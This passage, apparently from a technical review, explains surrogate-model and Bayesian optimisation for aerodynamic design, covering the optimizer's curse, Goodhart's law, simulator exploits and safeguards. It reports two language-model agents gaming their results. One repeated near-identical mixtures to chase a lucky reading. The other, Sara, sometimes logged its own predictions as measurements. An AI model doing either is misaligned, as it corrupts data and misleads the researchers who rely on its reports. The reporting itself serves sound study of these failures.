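*Bayesian optimization and topographic exploration of drag-reducing dimples for aerodynamic surfaces* (Lee, Yildizdag and Sheikh, 2026) applies the full cycle to a drag problem. Shallow dimples can lower or raise a surface's drag, depending on their shape. The researchers combined seven shapes, nine depths, five sizes and five degrees of stretching to get 1,575 designs. To evaluate a design, they ran a detailed simulation of turbulent flow through a channel with one dimpled wall.

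The search began with 50 simulated designs, five from earlier research and 45 chosen at random. Only 16 of these had less drag than a flat wall, and the best had 8.62% less. Bayesian optimisation then chose 100 more, using a mixture of four acquisition functions, and 79 of them reduced drag. The best was the twelfth it chose, a deep, elongated diamond with 13.2% less drag than the flat wall. Twelve random picks from the remaining designs would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

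The other 21 designs chosen by the model did not reduce drag. In an offline search, one of them could have become the final choice, but here each failed result went into the data for the next fit. Lee and colleagues simulated the best five designs again on a mesh about twice as fine in each direction. The drag reductions changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the designs' ranking stayed the same.

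The winning diamond was the deepest, most elongated and most tightly packed that the search allowed, so a better design may lie just outside the limits. The flow also had a far lower Reynolds number than the flow around a car, so the 13.2% does not apply to a car body.

### Batches and evaluations of different cost

A company with a computing cluster can simulate several designs at once. Taking the ten designs with the highest expected improvement would usually waste most of the runs, because the ten would be nearly identical. A common remedy is to choose one design, assume a result for it, refit the model and choose again. If the engineers assume 0.292 for B, the uncertainty about B and its neighbours shrinks, and they choose A next. The real results replace the assumed ones when they arrive.

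Some evaluations also take longer than others. The usual approach is to divide expected improvement by evaluation time. If A needs 10 hours of simulation and B needs 20 because its shape requires a finer mesh, A's expected improvement is 0.00020 per hour and B's is about 0.00011, so A now goes first.

The engineers may also have a choice between a coarse and a fine simulation of the same body. A standard model links the two by

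f_fine(x) = ρ f_coarse(x) + δ(x)

where ρ is a scaling factor and δ(x) is the remaining difference, with a Gaussian process of its own. The acquisition function then chooses a design and a level of accuracy together. If δ is nearly the same for all bodies, coarse runs can do most of the work. If it varies strongly with the shape of the rear window, they mislead the search, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that repeating them can use up the budget for little gain. They report one use of this approach in battery research, where small coin cells served as a cheap approximation of larger pouch cells.

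Some experiments produce useful measurements before they finish. The method in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) uses these early measurements to decide how to continue. For instance, a laboratory could drop a sample after a quick scan and skip a long durability test.

### When to stop

Most searches stop when the budget runs out. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) argue in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* that this can waste evaluations and guarantees nothing about the result. The dimple search had a fixed budget of 150 simulations, and the last 88 did not improve on the best design. Stopping after 20 rounds without progress would have avoided 68 of them, but on another problem the same rule could stop the search just before a large improvement.

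*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when no remaining design has an expected improvement greater than the cost of evaluating it, with both measured in the same units. Suppose a reduction of 0.001 in the drag coefficient is worth €20,000 to the carmaker and a simulation costs €1,000. A design is then worth simulating only if its expected improvement is more than 0.00005. B's expected improvement of 0.0023 is worth €46,000, so the search continues.

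Xie and colleagues prove that their rule, with a suitable acquisition function, does no worse on average than stopping after the first evaluation, counting the cost of evaluations. This guarantee is modest, but many other rules failed to meet it in their experiments. Wang and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. Their rule stops when the best design found is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Both guarantees assume that the Gaussian process describes the system well. If its error bars are too narrow, either rule can stop too early.

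### Why many variables cause trouble

A Gaussian process predicts how a new design will perform from the results of similar ones, and with many variables almost no two designs are similar. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random designs in d variables is √(d/6). With a length ℓ of 0.5 in the similarity formula, two designs at that distance have 51% of the maximum similarity when d is 2, and 0.5% when d is 16. Simulating one car then barely helps the model predict another. The model predicts the average for nearly every design, with a wide error bar, so the acquisition function gives most designs about the same score.

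Fitting ℓ can also fail. The software usually adjusts ℓ by following a gradient, but if ℓ starts too short, all the designs look unrelated and a small change in ℓ makes no difference to the fit, so the gradient vanishes. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identified this as a major cause of failure, and *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that it can occur even with few variables.

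Starting from longer lengths fixes this. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) made the expected length grow with the number of variables, and the standard method then beat specialised ones on several realistic problems. If ℓ grows with the square root of d, the typical similarity stays at 51% for any number of variables. This requires a stronger assumption that the drag changes gradually.

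More variables still make the task harder. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-tuned optimisation program called Ax on Ackley, a test function with many shallow valleys around one deep one. Ax ended 4.3 above the lowest possible value with 10 variables and 150 evaluations, and 6.5 above it with 20 variables and 200 evaluations. With evaluations spread evenly and no model, the results were about 19 and 20 above it.

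### Self-driving laboratories

In a *self-driving laboratory*, the cycle runs on physical experiments. Robots prepare and measure each sample, and an algorithm chooses the next one. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much the algorithm helps. In the median comparison, a reference method such as random sampling needed six times as many experiments as the algorithm to reach the same result. This factor tended to be larger with more variables, probably because adding variables slows random sampling even more than it slows Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm's improvement over the reference method peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, which would be 160 to 320 experiments for the 16 variables of DrivAerML.

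The factor of six probably overstates the method's benefit. The most common baseline was random sampling, which is easy to beat, and most comparisons looked up old results in a table instead of running new experiments. Only 40% of the 111 studies in the review measured the benefit.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a small but complete physical test. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match a target mixture to within the accuracy of the instrument. The researchers compared Bayesian optimisation with an agent based on Claude Opus 5, a language model that could write and run its own code. They did not tell the agent that the task was about colour. Each method had one run of 48 experiments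 per target, or 288 experiments in all.

| Target | Rounds needed by Bayesian optimisation | Rounds needed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | not reached in 48 | 11 |

The agent was faster on every target, partly because it started with fewer mixtures. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five planned ones, first equal parts of all the liquids and then each liquid alone. Counting only the rounds after these, the agent's lead on each of the first two targets shrinks from 11 rounds to 4. On the second target, Bayesian optimisation's final error was also half the agent's. With only one run per target, chance could explain differences of this size, though the failure on the third target is harder to explain that way.

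Most of these laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also designs and configures its own equipment. They tested it by making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals.

### Language-model agents with a statistical model

The agent in the colour experiment had Bayesian optimisation software installed but fitted its own simple curves instead. Brunzema and colleagues tested whether such an agent does better when it can use a Gaussian process. Their agent, Sara, used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 in most tests. Sara could get predictions, error bars and suggested designs from a program called lenz, and could accept or overrule the suggestions. The researchers repeated every test ten times.

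Sara did about as well as Ax without a description of the problem, but a description gave it a head start. For four simulated chemical reactions, the description gave the type of reaction and the meaning of the six variables, such as temperature and acidity. After 40 evaluations, Sara's median result was 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points below the highest possible yield, compared with 1.3 to 7.4 for Ax. LLAMBO, a method in which a language model proposes each experiment from a table of earlier results, ended 25 to 39 points below. It started well but could not refine its good early proposals.

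To measure what the statistical model contributed, the researchers gave the same agent the same instructions and a command line but hid lenz's predictions and suggestions. The agent alone did worse than the full system on Ackley and on Hartmann, another standard test function, where the best value of one variable depends on the others. It also did worse on random functions with 4 to 16 variables. On the chemical reactions and on tuning neural networks, the agent's final results were about as good as the full system's, and on two of these tasks it improved faster.

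Brunzema and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. The researchers calculated the reaction yields with their own formula, which multiplies a separate factor for each variable and adds only one interaction, between temperature and water. An agent can solve such a problem by tuning one variable at a time. The colour experiment probably had a similar structure, since each dye absorbs light largely independently of the others. In a car body, the effect of the rear window depends on the underbody and the ride height. This makes it more like the coupled problems, so a statistical model should be more useful there.

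The tests on standard functions may understate the benefit of the statistical model. The researchers had moved the optimum and renamed the variables, but the agent without the model still recognised Ackley in all ten runs and Hartmann in four, and used what it knew about their shapes. It could not recognise the random functions, but these favoured lenz because the researchers drew them from a Gaussian process, the kind of function that lenz's model assumes. In one coupled problem, the agent wrote a Gaussian process and a complete optimisation loop using only basic Python.

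### Errors that new measurements leave in place

Measuring again can introduce a new error if the readings are noisy. Suppose a wind-tunnel reading has a standard deviation of 0.001, and engineers test a body with a true coefficient of 0.290 ten times. The lowest of the ten readings will be about 0.2885 on average. If they use it as f*, every other candidate has to beat a value lower than the body's true coefficient. Averaging the ten readings reduces the random error to about 0.0003. The Gaussian process does this automatically if its noise setting is realistic, but with the noise set to zero it treats every reading as exact, including those that are low by chance.

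In the colour experiment, the best single reading determined the score, so a lucky repeat counted as progress. Once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a favourable reading. For the third target, it also ran simulations to plan the repeats, but this did not lower the error.

Some bad readings come from a failed measurement, and a laboratory can keep these out of the data. In one run in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent repeated an experiment twice because a peak in the measured spectrum was too wide, and it was to pass on the result only if the last attempt met the width limit. This is reasonable as long as the repeats depend on the quality of the measurement, but repeating an experiment until the yield looked good would produce the same bias as the lucky readings.

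The data also have to come from real measurements. In early trials, Sara occasionally recorded a prediction as if it were a measurement, which would make the model more confident in its own mistake. Brunzema and colleagues report that an explicit ban in the instructions prevented this.

More measurements do not help if they measure the wrong thing. For the second colour target, Bayesian optimisation and the agent both matched the absorption at all three wavelengths, yet their mixtures had visibly different colours. The instrument could not detect the difference, so more rounds would not have removed it. When the optimisers shrank the passenger car, CFD could have corrected its implausible drag but would not have restored the cabin volume, which was missing from the task. New simulations also do not correct the simulator's own error.

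Finally, the search may never reach the region where a measurement would help. On the third colour target, Bayesian optimisation still had an error about three times the agent's after 48 rounds. Its later mixtures were almost all red, and more rounds in that narrow region might not have helped. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a remedy that, in each round, sets the model's assumed average for untested designs to a random value between the worst and best results so far. When that value is close to the best result, designs far from those already tested look promising, and the search moves towards them. A laboratory using this method produced high-quality films of strontium titanate, a crystalline oxide, after 44 growth runs.

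## Why the best-scoring design disappoints

A design that scores best in a search can perform worse than predicted for four reasons. The search may have chosen, from many slightly wrong predictions, one that was too favourable by chance. It may have reached designs unlike any in the training data, where the model's errors are large. The score may leave out something the engineers need. Or the simulator that produced the data may be wrong in a way that favours the chosen design.

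Running a new CFD simulation of the design reveals errors caused by lucky predictions and unfamiliar designs, but it repeats the simulator's own faults and cannot detect anything missing from the score. Engineers call it *model exploitation* when an optimiser reaches a good predicted score through an error in the model rather than a better design.

### Picking the lowest of many predictions

Suppose 1,000 car bodies all have a true drag coefficient of exactly 0.300, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.004. The model is right on average. But the lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest prediction is about

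0.300 − 3.24 × 0.004 = 0.287

An engineer who chooses this body expects a reduction of 0.013 and gets none.

Real bodies differ, so suppose their true drag coefficients also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.004, independently of the errors. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(0.004² + 0.004²) = 0.0057, and the lowest is about 0.282. Real differences and errors contribute equally to that spread, so on average only half of the chosen body's predicted advantage over the average body is real, and its true drag coefficient is about 0.291. That is still better than the average of 0.300. The best body in the pool has a drag coefficient of about 0.287, but the engineer can't tell which one it is.

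In general, if the true values have a standard deviation of σ_f and the errors one of σ_e, the real share of the advantage is σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²). For the same 1,000 bodies, models of different accuracy give these results:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted drag of the winner | True drag of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| 0.002 | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 0.004 | 0.282 | 0.291 |
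| 0.008 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

The least accurate model gives the lowest prediction and produces the worst body. So a carmaker that compared two suppliers' models by the score each predicted for its best design would tend to buy the less accurate one.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decisions such as choosing the project with the highest estimated value. They showed that the decision-maker should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest one favours overestimates, which statisticians also call *selection bias*. With three equally good options and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54, although the decision-maker now picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are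 3 apart, the average shortfall is 0.07.

The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures, which show a larger and more persistent effect.

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. Two researchers at Ohio State University, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that for N candidates it is at most

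2σ √(ln N)

on average, if the errors have a mean of zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They also constructed cases in which it really does grow at this rate. For the 1,000 bodies the limit is 0.021, compared with an actual overestimate of 0.013. With only 10 bodies the overestimate is already 0.006, and with a million it is 0.019. Similar bodies also tend to share the same error. If the 1,000 bodies came in ten families, each with a single error common to all its members, the overestimate would be the same as for ten bodies.

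A gradient search has the same bias, even though it doesn't choose from a list of 1,000 bodies. Near a body that is already good, the true slopes are close to zero, so the model's slopes are largely error. Suppose there are 16 variables, and the model's slope for each is wrong by 0.0001 per millimetre. If every variable moves 5 millimetres in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √16 × 0.0005 = 0.002. The search moves each variable in the direction that lowers the predicted drag, so all 16 errors add up to a false reduction of 0.008. That is four times the typical error of a random move, and with 2,048 variables it would be about 45 times. The more variables there are, the less we can learn from a test on random designs about the error at the end of a search.

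### Goodhart's law and rare large errors

These effects are examples of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

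*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. *Regressional* Goodhart is the case of the 1,000 bodies, where the prediction and the truth are imperfectly correlated. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which the correlation holds. *Causal* Goodhart is the case of the plant whose cooling valve was open whenever the plant ran hot, which made closing the valve look like a way to cool it. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people or programs game the measure, which does not happen when the design is the shape of a car.

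*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when optimizing a measure further stops helping and when it does harm. It proves that this depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

In the car-body example, with bell-curve errors alone, searching 10,000 bodies instead of 100 improves the winner's true drag coefficient from about 0.293 to 0.289. Now suppose the model underestimates the drag coefficient of one body in 1,000, chosen at random, by a further 0.050. A pool of 100 usually contains no such body, but a pool of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win, even if other bodies have less real drag. The larger search now worsens the winner's average true drag coefficient from about 0.294 to 0.296, while its predicted value falls to about 0.24.

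### High average accuracy, worst possible choice

Engineers usually judge a model by its average error on test designs, which one bad prediction in 1,000 hardly changes. Ma and Zhao proved that near-perfect average accuracy can accompany the worst possible choice, and their proof needs only a simple example. Let 500 bodies have a drag coefficient of 0.290 and 500 have 0.300. A model predicts all of them exactly, except that it gives 0.289 for one of the worse bodies. Its R² is

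1 − 0.011² / (1,000 × 0.005²) = 0.995

and yet the body it ranks first, known as its *champion*, is one of the worst. Adding more bodies brings R² as close to 1 as anyone likes without changing the choice.

A very inaccurate model can also identify the best design. If two bodies have drag coefficients of 0.290 and 0.300 and the model predicts 0.290 and 0.320, its R² is −7, but it ranks them correctly.

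Another of their theorems shows that one model can identify the best design while another with the same average error does not. Suppose we want the body with the least drag out of 1,000, where one has a drag coefficient of 0.290 and the rest have 0.300. Model A is off by 0.0004 on every body, too little to change the winner. Model B is exact except on one of the 0.300 bodies, for which it predicts 0.287. Their mean squared errors are almost the same, but only model A ranks the best body first.

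These examples don't show what usually happens. Ma and Zhao tested real models on three problems small enough for every true answer to be known. The candidates were settings for machine-learning programs and designs for small neural networks, not physical objects. Across 432 fitted models, a higher R² tended to go with better choices. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the two problems with program settings, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural networks.

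Two models can overrate random candidates about equally often but differ greatly in how often they overrate their top choice. In one example, both models were linear formulas fitted to one of the problems by the same method. On random candidates, one overrated 24.7% by more than a set tolerance and the other 25.2%. The researchers then used each model to pick the highest-scoring candidate from pools of 1,000. One model's pick was never overrated by more than the tolerance, while the other's always was. The difference depended on whether the errors fell on candidates near the top of the ranking.

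In a further test, a model was trained only on the worse half of the candidates, and its top choice was accepted without a check. The model predicted a score of 0.43 for that candidate, which actually scored 0.34. To find a good candidate, the model had to predict scores higher than nearly all of those in its training data.

### Searching beyond the training range

Selection bias is limited by the spread of the errors, but that spread can grow without limit outside the training range. Suppose a tail raised by h millimetres gives a true drag coefficient of

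f(h) = 0.300 − 0.0004h + 0.00001h²

which is lowest at 20 millimetres. Engineers simulate tails between 0 and 10 millimetres and fit a straight line, about 0.2998 − 0.0003h. Over that range the line is never off by more than 0.0002. But it keeps falling, so a search that may go up to 60 millimetres will go all the way. The line predicts 0.282 there, and the true value is 0.312, which is worse than the original car. A more flexible formula would pick up the slight bend in the data and handle this case well. It would still miss a change in the airflow that begins only at 30 millimetres.

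Affinita and colleagues ran into the same problem with a neural network when they designed a wing for a 65-gram glider. Eighteen numbers describe the wing's cross-section, and NeuralFoil, a network trained on results from the airfoil program XFOIL, predicts the forces on the wing. For each shape, one program finds the best way to move the elevator (the flap at the tail). A gradient search then adjusts the shape. In the landing task, the glider starts level at 6 metres per second, from heights of 2 to 5 metres, and has to touch down gently in as short a distance as possible. Each flight gets a score, where lower is better, that combines the glider's position, sinking speed and angle at the end.

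NeuralFoil returns a confidence value with every prediction. The researchers ran the search once with a minimum confidence and once without. Without the minimum, the search reached a predicted score of 160, which was 17% better than the 192 it reached with the minimum (lower is better), but the confidence had dropped almost to zero. The resulting wing section was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower surface, so nobody could build it.

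Affinita and colleagues then tried to check both wings with XFOIL, but it failed to reach a solution for the unconstrained wing at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. At the rest, NeuralFoil's median error was 13%, compared with 3.5% for the constrained wing. The 13% may well be too low, because it covers only the conditions that XFOIL could solve. XFOIL also fails on some real wings when the flow separates from the surface, so the crossing surfaces are stronger evidence against this design than the failed runs. This comparison of two designs on one task shows that a search can exploit this network, but not how often it will.

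Car designs drift in a similar way. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (Seiler, Talabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a car body with 2,048 numbers, which a network turns into a shape. Very few combinations of those numbers produce anything like a car, and little keeps a plain gradient search among them. The researchers changed the shapes of 100 cars until a second network predicted 30% less drag. Plain gradient search, and several methods meant to prevent the drift, made surfaces lumpy or too smooth and merged wheels into the body.

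They then simulated 20 cars per method. For the five methods with a reported average, drag fell by an average of 14% to 21% instead of 30%. Some bodies were so distorted that the simulation failed. The researchers' own method, which repeatedly pulls the shape back towards real cars, reduced drag by 17%.

Most of the shortfall must come from the network's errors, though Seiler and colleagues also point to friction. Their network predicted only the drag from pressure, while the simulation also included friction. If friction stayed the same, a 30% cut in pressure drag would be a smaller percentage of the total. But to turn 30% into 17%, friction would have to make up more than 40% of the original drag, and the researchers themselves call it negligible for cars.

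### A target that leaves something out

Three of the other methods in the car study reduced the simulated drag by two to four percentage points more than the researchers' own method. These reductions were probably accurate, because the designs were smooth blobs without wheels, which do have less drag than a car. The target did not require wheels, just as the optimisers that shrank the passenger car had no minimum volume. Neither more accurate predictions nor a perfect simulator would help in such cases.

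Many of the best-documented examples come from evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. One team evolved a lens system that was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

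In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walked, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault at the end to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

A corrected score can still reward the wrong design, as Peter Krcah found when evolving simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. The next score was how far above the ground a creature raised the block that had started lowest. Some scores became nearly ten times better, but the creatures still did not jump. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled over, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

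A design goal can seem sensible and still leave out something important. Engineers often choose a wing for its ratio of lift to drag, a standard measure of efficiency, and plan the flight afterwards. In the glider study, Affinita and colleagues compared this method with designing the wing and its control together for the longest glide. The wings with the best ratio glided 41 metres on average, and those designed together with their control glided 60. The ratio is a sensible measure for gliding, and choosing wings by it was still the second-best of the methods that produced a usable wing from every starting shape. It is the wrong goal for a short landing, because the best wing for that task was thick and curved and worked as an air brake.

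### Faults in the simulator

Evolutionary search has also exploited plain mistakes in simulators. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, the simulator moved them forward in small time steps by Euler's method:

new position = old position + velocity × time step

For a part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, each time step of length Δt multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a time step of one millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which friction with the water would easily hide. At ten swings a second, the energy grows about 50-fold every second. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly and used this added energy to shoot through the water. In the jumping experiments, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision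 code that threw them into the air.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case with soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed the cells out with a strong force, and the robots moved across the floor by vibrating.

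In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so it came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing. In another project, physicists wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy formula, the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

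These searches scored every candidate directly in the simulator, without a learned model. Most design projects use a simulator as the reference evaluation, so an extra reference evaluation would have confirmed the false result. Researchers noticed the faults by watching the creatures or because the scores were suspiciously good.

The collection is not evidence of how common such faults are, because its organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions. Commercial flow solvers have had far more testing than these simulators, so outright bugs should be rarer in them. Their weak points are well-known approximations, such as a coarse mesh or a simple turbulence formula. An optimiser can exploit those too, and the resulting designs will look much more plausible than a vibrating robot.

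### Models that hold up

The best-scoring design does not always disappoint, and the size of the shortfall varies greatly. In Leibovici and colleagues' search over car-like blocks, the eight designs had on average 0.0026 more drag than predicted, about a tenth of their average improvement over the best comparable designs in the data. This is good evidence that selection bias can be small compared with a real gain. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the search stayed within the range of the data.

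Sometimes the chosen design is better than predicted. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares several learned models in a search for a high ratio of lift to drag. In three of the searches, the simulated ratio exceeded the prediction:

| Predicted ratio | Simulated ratio | R² along the search path |
|---|---|---|
| 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.33 |
| 6.73 | 6.94 | 0.80 |
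| 4.87 | 5.84 | 0.20 |

A model fitted to few samples can smooth away the peaks in the data and so underestimate the best designs, which may have happened here. But the search whose design outperformed its prediction by the widest margin also ended with the worst design. Another model, trained on samples from a generator, had an R² of about 0.96 and led to a better design.

Some types of model are less prone to overrating their top-scoring candidates. In the tests by Ma and Zhao, random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but the share of top-scoring candidates they overrated fell to zero as the pools grew. Both types predict by averaging known results, so they can't predict a score above the best one in their data. This probably explains why their top candidates weren't overrated, but it also means their predictions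 can't show that a design is better than anything measured so far.

The water network of Allen and colleagues is still the clearest success far outside its training data. It was trained on straight lines and then used to design curved cups.

NeuralFoil's error depended on which goal the engineers set and how far they let the search go. In the airfoil tasks of Fazliani and colleagues, it was accurate on the best designs for one goal but overestimated their performance for another. In the glider study, it led the unconstrained search to a wing that could not exist. An error figure for the network alone would not have distinguished these cases.

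## Keeping the search where the model is reliable

When engineers cannot collect new data during the search, they need another way to keep the optimiser away from designs like the glider wing whose surfaces crossed. Some safeguards change the score that the optimiser improves, some forbid part of the design space, and others change how the model learns. All of them have to estimate where the model is wrong from the existing data, which was not enough to make the model accurate in those regions.

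### Disagreement among several models

An *ensemble* is a group of models that learn the same task separately, for example neural networks that start from different random weights. For M models, the mean prediction and the disagreement at design x are

m̄(x) = (1/M) Σ mⱼ(x)

s(x) = √[ (1/M) Σ (mⱼ(x) − m̄(x))² ]

A cautious offline search for low drag minimises m̄(x) + κs(x), whereas the confidence-bound rule of Bayesian optimisation subtracts κs.

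Suppose five networks predict drag coefficients for two bodies:

| Body | Five predictions | Mean | Disagreement | Mean + disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.285, 0.286, 0.287, 0.288, 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.0014 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.262, 0.274, 0.281, 0.290, 0.298 | 0.281 | 0.0125 | 0.294 |

B has the lower mean, but with κ = 1 the search selects A. A stricter rule that uses the worst of the five predictions also selects A.

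The method assumes that the networks make different errors, but networks that learned from the same cars share many of them. If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two networks' errors have a correlation of ρ, the disagreement is about σ√(1 − ρ), while the error of the mean of M networks is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). With σ = 0.004, ρ = 0.75 and five networks, the disagreement is about 0.002 and the error of the mean is 0.0036. Using 100 networks reduces that error only to 0.0035. Straight lines fitted to tails between 0 and 10 millimetres are an extreme case, because at 60 millimetres they agree closely on a drag coefficient that is far too low.

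An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computing, both for training and at every step of the search.

### A minimum confidence

Some networks return a confidence value c(x) with each prediction, and engineers can require c(x) ≥ c_min. Unlike a penalty, this limit holds no matter how large the predicted improvement is. It was enough to keep the glider wing buildable, and it adds almost no computation.

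The limit works only if the confidence falls wherever the predictions go wrong. The confidence is the output of a learned model, so the optimiser may find shapes for which the confidence is wrongly high. Searches also tend to end at the limit, as the search for a high lift-to-drag ratio did with NeuralFoil. Engineers have to choose c_min before they know how quickly the errors grow.

### Penalties for distance from the data

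A distance penalty adds λd(x) to the predicted drag, where d(x) measures how far design x lies from the existing designs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that supports using such a penalty. They study AI agents that learn from an imperfect reward, but the mathematics also applies to choosing a design.

Let r be the correlation between predicted and true performance over the existing designs. Measure both in standard deviations above the average, so that higher is better. If a search returns designs with an average predicted performance of P, their average true performance is at least

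rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

Here χ² measures how much the search changes the mix of designs. It is calculated by dividing each design's frequency in the search results by its frequency in the data, averaging the squares of these ratios over the data, and subtracting 1.

Suppose r is 0.9 and the predictions follow a bell curve. A search that returns only the best-predicted 10% of designs makes each of them ten times as common, so χ² is 9 and P is 1.75. The guaranteed true performance is 0.5 standard deviations above average. For the best-predicted 1%, χ² is 99 and P rises to 2.67, but the guarantee falls to 1.8 standard deviations below average. That is the worst case, and if the errors also followed a bell curve, the true performance of these designs would average 2.4 standard deviations above that of existing designs. For a design that never occurs in the data, χ² is infinite and there is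 no guarantee, because a correlation over existing designs doesn't limit the error elsewhere.

Engineers often use a simpler measure of distance. In the car study by Seiler and colleagues, the ordinary gradient search already had a penalty of λ|z − z₀|², where z is the list of 2,048 numbers describing the body and z₀ is its starting value. The surfaces still became lumpy. The penalty depends on how far z moves but not in which direction, and in a space with so many dimensions, a short move in one direction can ruin a wheel while a longer move in another produces a different but realistic car.

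### Pulling car bodies back towards real ones

Seiler and colleagues wanted a correction that depends on what cars look like. They simulated 1,036 cars from ShapeNet, a public collection of three-dimensional shapes, and used 836 for training. They trained one network to turn the 2,048 numbers into a body and another to predict its pressure drag. They also trained a *flow-matching* model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into the numbers of a realistic car. Flow-matching models are closely related to the diffusion models used to generate designs.

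The search repeats this cycle:

1. Take 20 gradient steps that lower the predicted drag. Call the result ẑ and its predicted drag c.
2. Mix in random noise ε to get 0.8ẑ + 0.2ε, which blurs the small distortions that the gradient steps have added.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the flow-matching model, which pulls the body back towards real cars. The model receives c as a target, so that it keeps most of the reduction in drag.
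4. Start the next cycle from the corrected body.

In a test on chairs, where the goal was to reduce the volume by 70%, the search without the target from step 3 failed on 30% of the chairs because the correction kept undoing the progress. With the target, it succeeded on all of them and took less than half as many training steps on average.

The table gives the results for the 20 simulated cars per method, each optimised for a predicted 30% reduction in drag.

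| Method | Average simulated reduction | Average error in predicted drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with distance penalty | not given | 0.048 |
| Flow matching guided by drag, without gradient steps | 20.63% | 0.052 |
| The same with extra terms for realism (ICTM) | 20.98% | 0.049 |
| Gradient search with a penalty for unrealistic shapes (SGO) | 19.27% | 0.045 |
| Search over the generator's starting noise (D-Flow) | 14.47% | 0.061 |
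| Alternating search and correction (the new method) | 17.35% | 0.041 |

Three rival methods achieved larger reductions than the new method, partly because their designs had smoothed bodies without wheels. Over all 100 optimised cars, the new method's bodies resembled real cars most closely on all of the researchers' six measures.

The new method produced realistic shapes, but the drag predictions were still inaccurate. The average error was 0.041, compared with 0.048 for gradient search. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.300, a predicted 30% reduction is 0.090, and an error of 0.041 is almost half of that.

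The differences between methods are also uncertain, because twenty cars is a small sample and the paper gives no error bars for these averages. The averages can only include bodies that the solver could handle, since a failed simulation gives no drag value.

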